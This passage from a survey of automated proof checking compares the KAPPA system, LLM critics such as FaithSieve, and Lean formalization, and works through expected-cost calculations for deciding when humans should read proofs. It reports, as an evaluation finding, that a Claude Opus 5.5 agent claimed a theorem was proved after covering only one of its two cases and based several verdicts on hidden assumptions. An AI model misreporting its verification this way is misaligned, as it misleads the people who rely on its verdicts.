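A recorded issue also includes the type of problem. In a short test paper by She and Wang, a lemma states that the sample variance $s^2$ is at most $\frac{1}{n}\sum x_i^2$. This is false for the two observations 1 and −1, for which $s^2 = 2$ and the right side is 1. A corollary uses the lemma to conclude that $s^2 \le 2$ if no observation exceeds 1 in absolute value. The corollary is true, but its proof is invalid. KAPPA recorded an error in the lemma and a gap in the argument for the corollary, whereas a system that only looked for some proof of the corollary would have verified the corollary.

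An unfinished check does not count against the paper, whereas LeanTutor counted it against the student. The conditional verdict also shows a human reader which assumptions to check. For one theorem, KAPPA defined a random process called the Brownian bridge by its properties, without assuming that such a process exists. Its report flags the process's existence for a person to confirm, because the theorem would be vacuous if no such process existed.

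She and Wang tested KAPPA on the uncorrected versions of three published papers whose authors later corrected an error. KAPPA found each of these errors at the step identified in the correction. It also reported nine further problems, which She and Wang confirmed by hand. Most were missing conditions at the edge of a definition, but two were theorems that are false as stated.

The models may have seen two of the three corrections in training. The third appeared in September 2026, after the models' June cutoff. It concerns a corollary about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples, whose proof needs a condition that fails for part of a parameter range. KAPPA proved in Lean that the condition fails exactly when the parameter is between 2 and $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$, the same range the authors gave.

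For comparison, She and Wang gave the same papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of KAPPA's two models, as an agent with access to Lean. The agent also found the three published errors. It classified 20 of the 23 results correctly, while KAPPA classified all 23. But six of the agent's verdicts rested on a hidden assumption, a narrower statement than the paper's, or no Lean evidence. It reported one theorem as proved after covering only one of its two cases. None of KAPPA's verdicts had these problems.

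These results don't give useful error rates. The 95% Wilson interval for a system that misses none of three known errors includes miss rates as high as 56%. She and Wang also chose papers that Mathlib could mostly express, and they say that 42 results in seven papers are too few to estimate error rates. First checks of the test papers and published papers cost $10 to $65 and took one to three hours.

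### Choosing a method by expected cost

Whether any of these systems is worth using depends on what its mistakes cost. Let $c_A$ be the cost of accepting a flawed proof, $c_R$ the cost of rejecting a valid one, and $h$ the cost of having a person read a proof. Let $v$ again be the share of incoming proofs that are valid. One can then choose a method in four steps:

1. State $c_A$, $c_R$ and $h$ in the same unit, such as minutes of staff time.
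2. Estimate $v$ and the error rates from a labeled sample of the proofs that the method will receive.
3. Compute the expected cost per proof of letting each method decide alone, and add its running cost:

$$v \cdot \text{FRR} \cdot c_R + (1 - v) \cdot \text{FAR} \cdot c_A$$

4. For each verdict, compute the share $q$ of proofs with that verdict that are valid. Accepting them costs $(1-q)\,c_A$ each on average, rejecting them costs $q\,c_R$, and having a person read them costs $h$. Take the cheapest.

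A person should therefore read the proofs for which

$$\frac{h}{c_R} < q < 1 - \frac{h}{c_A}.$$

This assumes that the person is always right. An unresolved case counts as a separate verdict. In the invented example from the second section, the formal route left 40% of valid proofs and 75% of flawed ones unresolved, so an unresolved result roughly halves the odds that a proof is valid.

If Lean and a critic both give verdicts, $q$ should come from counts of each pair of verdicts. In that example, acceptance by the formal route multiplied the odds of validity by 11.7, and acceptance by the critic multiplied them by 3.1. Their product is about 36, but as with repeated passes, the true factor would be smaller if the methods share errors.

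Suppose a tutor marking coursework needs 6 minutes to read a proof, wrongly failing a student's proof loses 60 minutes to appeals and discouragement, and wrongly passing one loses 10 minutes because the student misses a correction. These times are invented, but the error rates were measured on the 200 university-level proofs, 65% of which were valid.

| Procedure | Expected cost per proof |
|---|---|
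| Tutor reads every proof | 6.0 minutes |
| Direct critic decides alone | 6.8 minutes |
| FaithSieve decides alone | 3.0 minutes |
| Direct critic, and a tutor reads its rejections | 2.8 minutes |
| FaithSieve, and a tutor reads its rejections | 2.5 minutes |

If the software decides alone, FaithSieve saves almost four minutes per proof compared with the direct critic. If a tutor reads the rejections, the saving falls to about 20 seconds, because FaithSieve's advantage was making fewer false rejections and the tutor now corrects those. At $40 an hour, 20 seconds is worth about 23 cents. FaithSieve uses about 124,000 more tokens per proof, which would cost 62 cents at $5 per million, so the direct critic with a tutor is the better choice in this example.

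A tutor should read the proofs that FaithSieve rejects, because about 12% of them are valid and rejecting them unread loses about 7.4 minutes on average. If a wrong rejection lost less than about 49 minutes, as it might for ungraded practice, letting FaithSieve's rejections stand would lose less time than reading the proofs. Error rates on real students' proofs may also be quite different from those on GPT-4o's proofs, as LeanSide's 27% false rejection rate suggests.

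Suppose that only one in ten claimed new theorems is valid. Accepting a false theorem wastes 1,000 hours of other people's work, rejecting a true one wastes 500 hours, and an expert needs 40 hours to referee a proof. With FaithSieve's university error rates, a proof that it accepts has only a 55% chance of being valid. Accepting that proof unread would waste about 450 hours on average, far more than the 40 hours needed to referee it, so the expert should read it. A proof that FaithSieve rejects has a 0.8% chance of being valid, so returning it to the authors unread would waste only about 4 hours on average.

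Under this policy, the expert reads 17% of the claims, and the average loss is about 10 hours per claim, compared with 40 hours for reading everything and about 81 for relying on the software alone. Research-level proofs are probably harder to judge than textbook ones. With GPT-5.5's error rates on VerifierBench, the average loss under the same policy is about 23 hours per claim, still less than for reading everything.

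Experts make mistakes too. If the referee misses one flawed proof in ten, those misses add an expected 45 hours or so of work for each proof that FaithSieve passes on. A Lean proof of a carefully checked statement would save most of that time, so formalization would be worthwhile if it took less than about 45 hours. She and Wang say that an expert can need weeks to formalize one statistics paper. A KAPPA run takes far less than 45 hours, but it may end with unfinished results or a list of assumptions that someone still has to check.

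### Should critics judge only the statement?

FaithSieve and KAPPA both ask models to examine the steps of a prose proof. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that critics should leave proofs alone:

1. People turn to model critics because nobody can audit a long argument line by line. In mathematics, Lean can do this once the argument is formal.
2. The difficult part is to translate the theorem's statement faithfully. Given a faithful statement, writing the formal proof is the easier task.
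3. The kernel then checks the proof without human graders. Several critics can be confidently wrong together, whereas the kernel's verdict does not depend on training.
4. What remains is whether the formal statement says what people meant. No program can check this mechanically, so it is the one job that needs a judge.

Miranda criticizes QEDBench, the benchmark of university-level proofs described earlier. He says it mentions formal proof checking once and rules it out because of the cost of annotation. He prefers benchmarks that measure whether an agent can write a formal theorem that covers everything it should, which he says agents mostly cannot do yet.

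Without a statement judge, 5 of MAGENTA's 11 certificates were wrong, which supports the emphasis on statements. The argument also fits the new-theorem example, where readers mainly want to know whether the theorem is true.

The main reply is that formal proofs take a lot of work to produce, although Lean can check a finished one with very little compute. Yuan and colleagues could not state some of their problems in Lean, and the best prover in their main comparison proved only about a fifth of the rest. QEDBench's decision was therefore reasonable for a benchmark that needed verdicts on more than 1,300 proofs. The strength of this reply depends on the field and the date. KAPPA and Pegden's Trellis formalized parts of recent papers in hours or days, in subjects that Mathlib covers fairly well. In areas where the basic definitions are missing, formalization still takes a lot of work, and critics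 are the only automatic way to check most proofs.

Critics can also misjudge whether a statement is faithful. FaithSieve's check accepted 13 of 20 unfaithful statements, a higher false acceptance rate than any critic on VerifierBench had on flawed proofs. The tasks and samples differ, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that models judge statements more reliably than proofs.

A formal proof of a theorem by another route does not help a tutor who is marking the original argument, or a researcher who wants to reuse part of it. In two of the three published papers that KAPPA checked, the corrected theorem was true and only its proof was wrong, so such a proof in Lean would not have revealed the error.

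Miranda's approach could extend to these cases by formalizing every step and having critics judge only the translations, but the critic would have to judge many statements instead of one. The olympiad proofs in *FaithSieve* contained about 15 inferences on average, and its check wrongly rejected 10 of 115 faithful statements. If those mistakes were independent, all 15 translations of a valid proof would pass on the first attempt only about 26% of the time. Revising rejected translations would raise that share, but each new attempt could produce an unfaithful statement that the check accepts.
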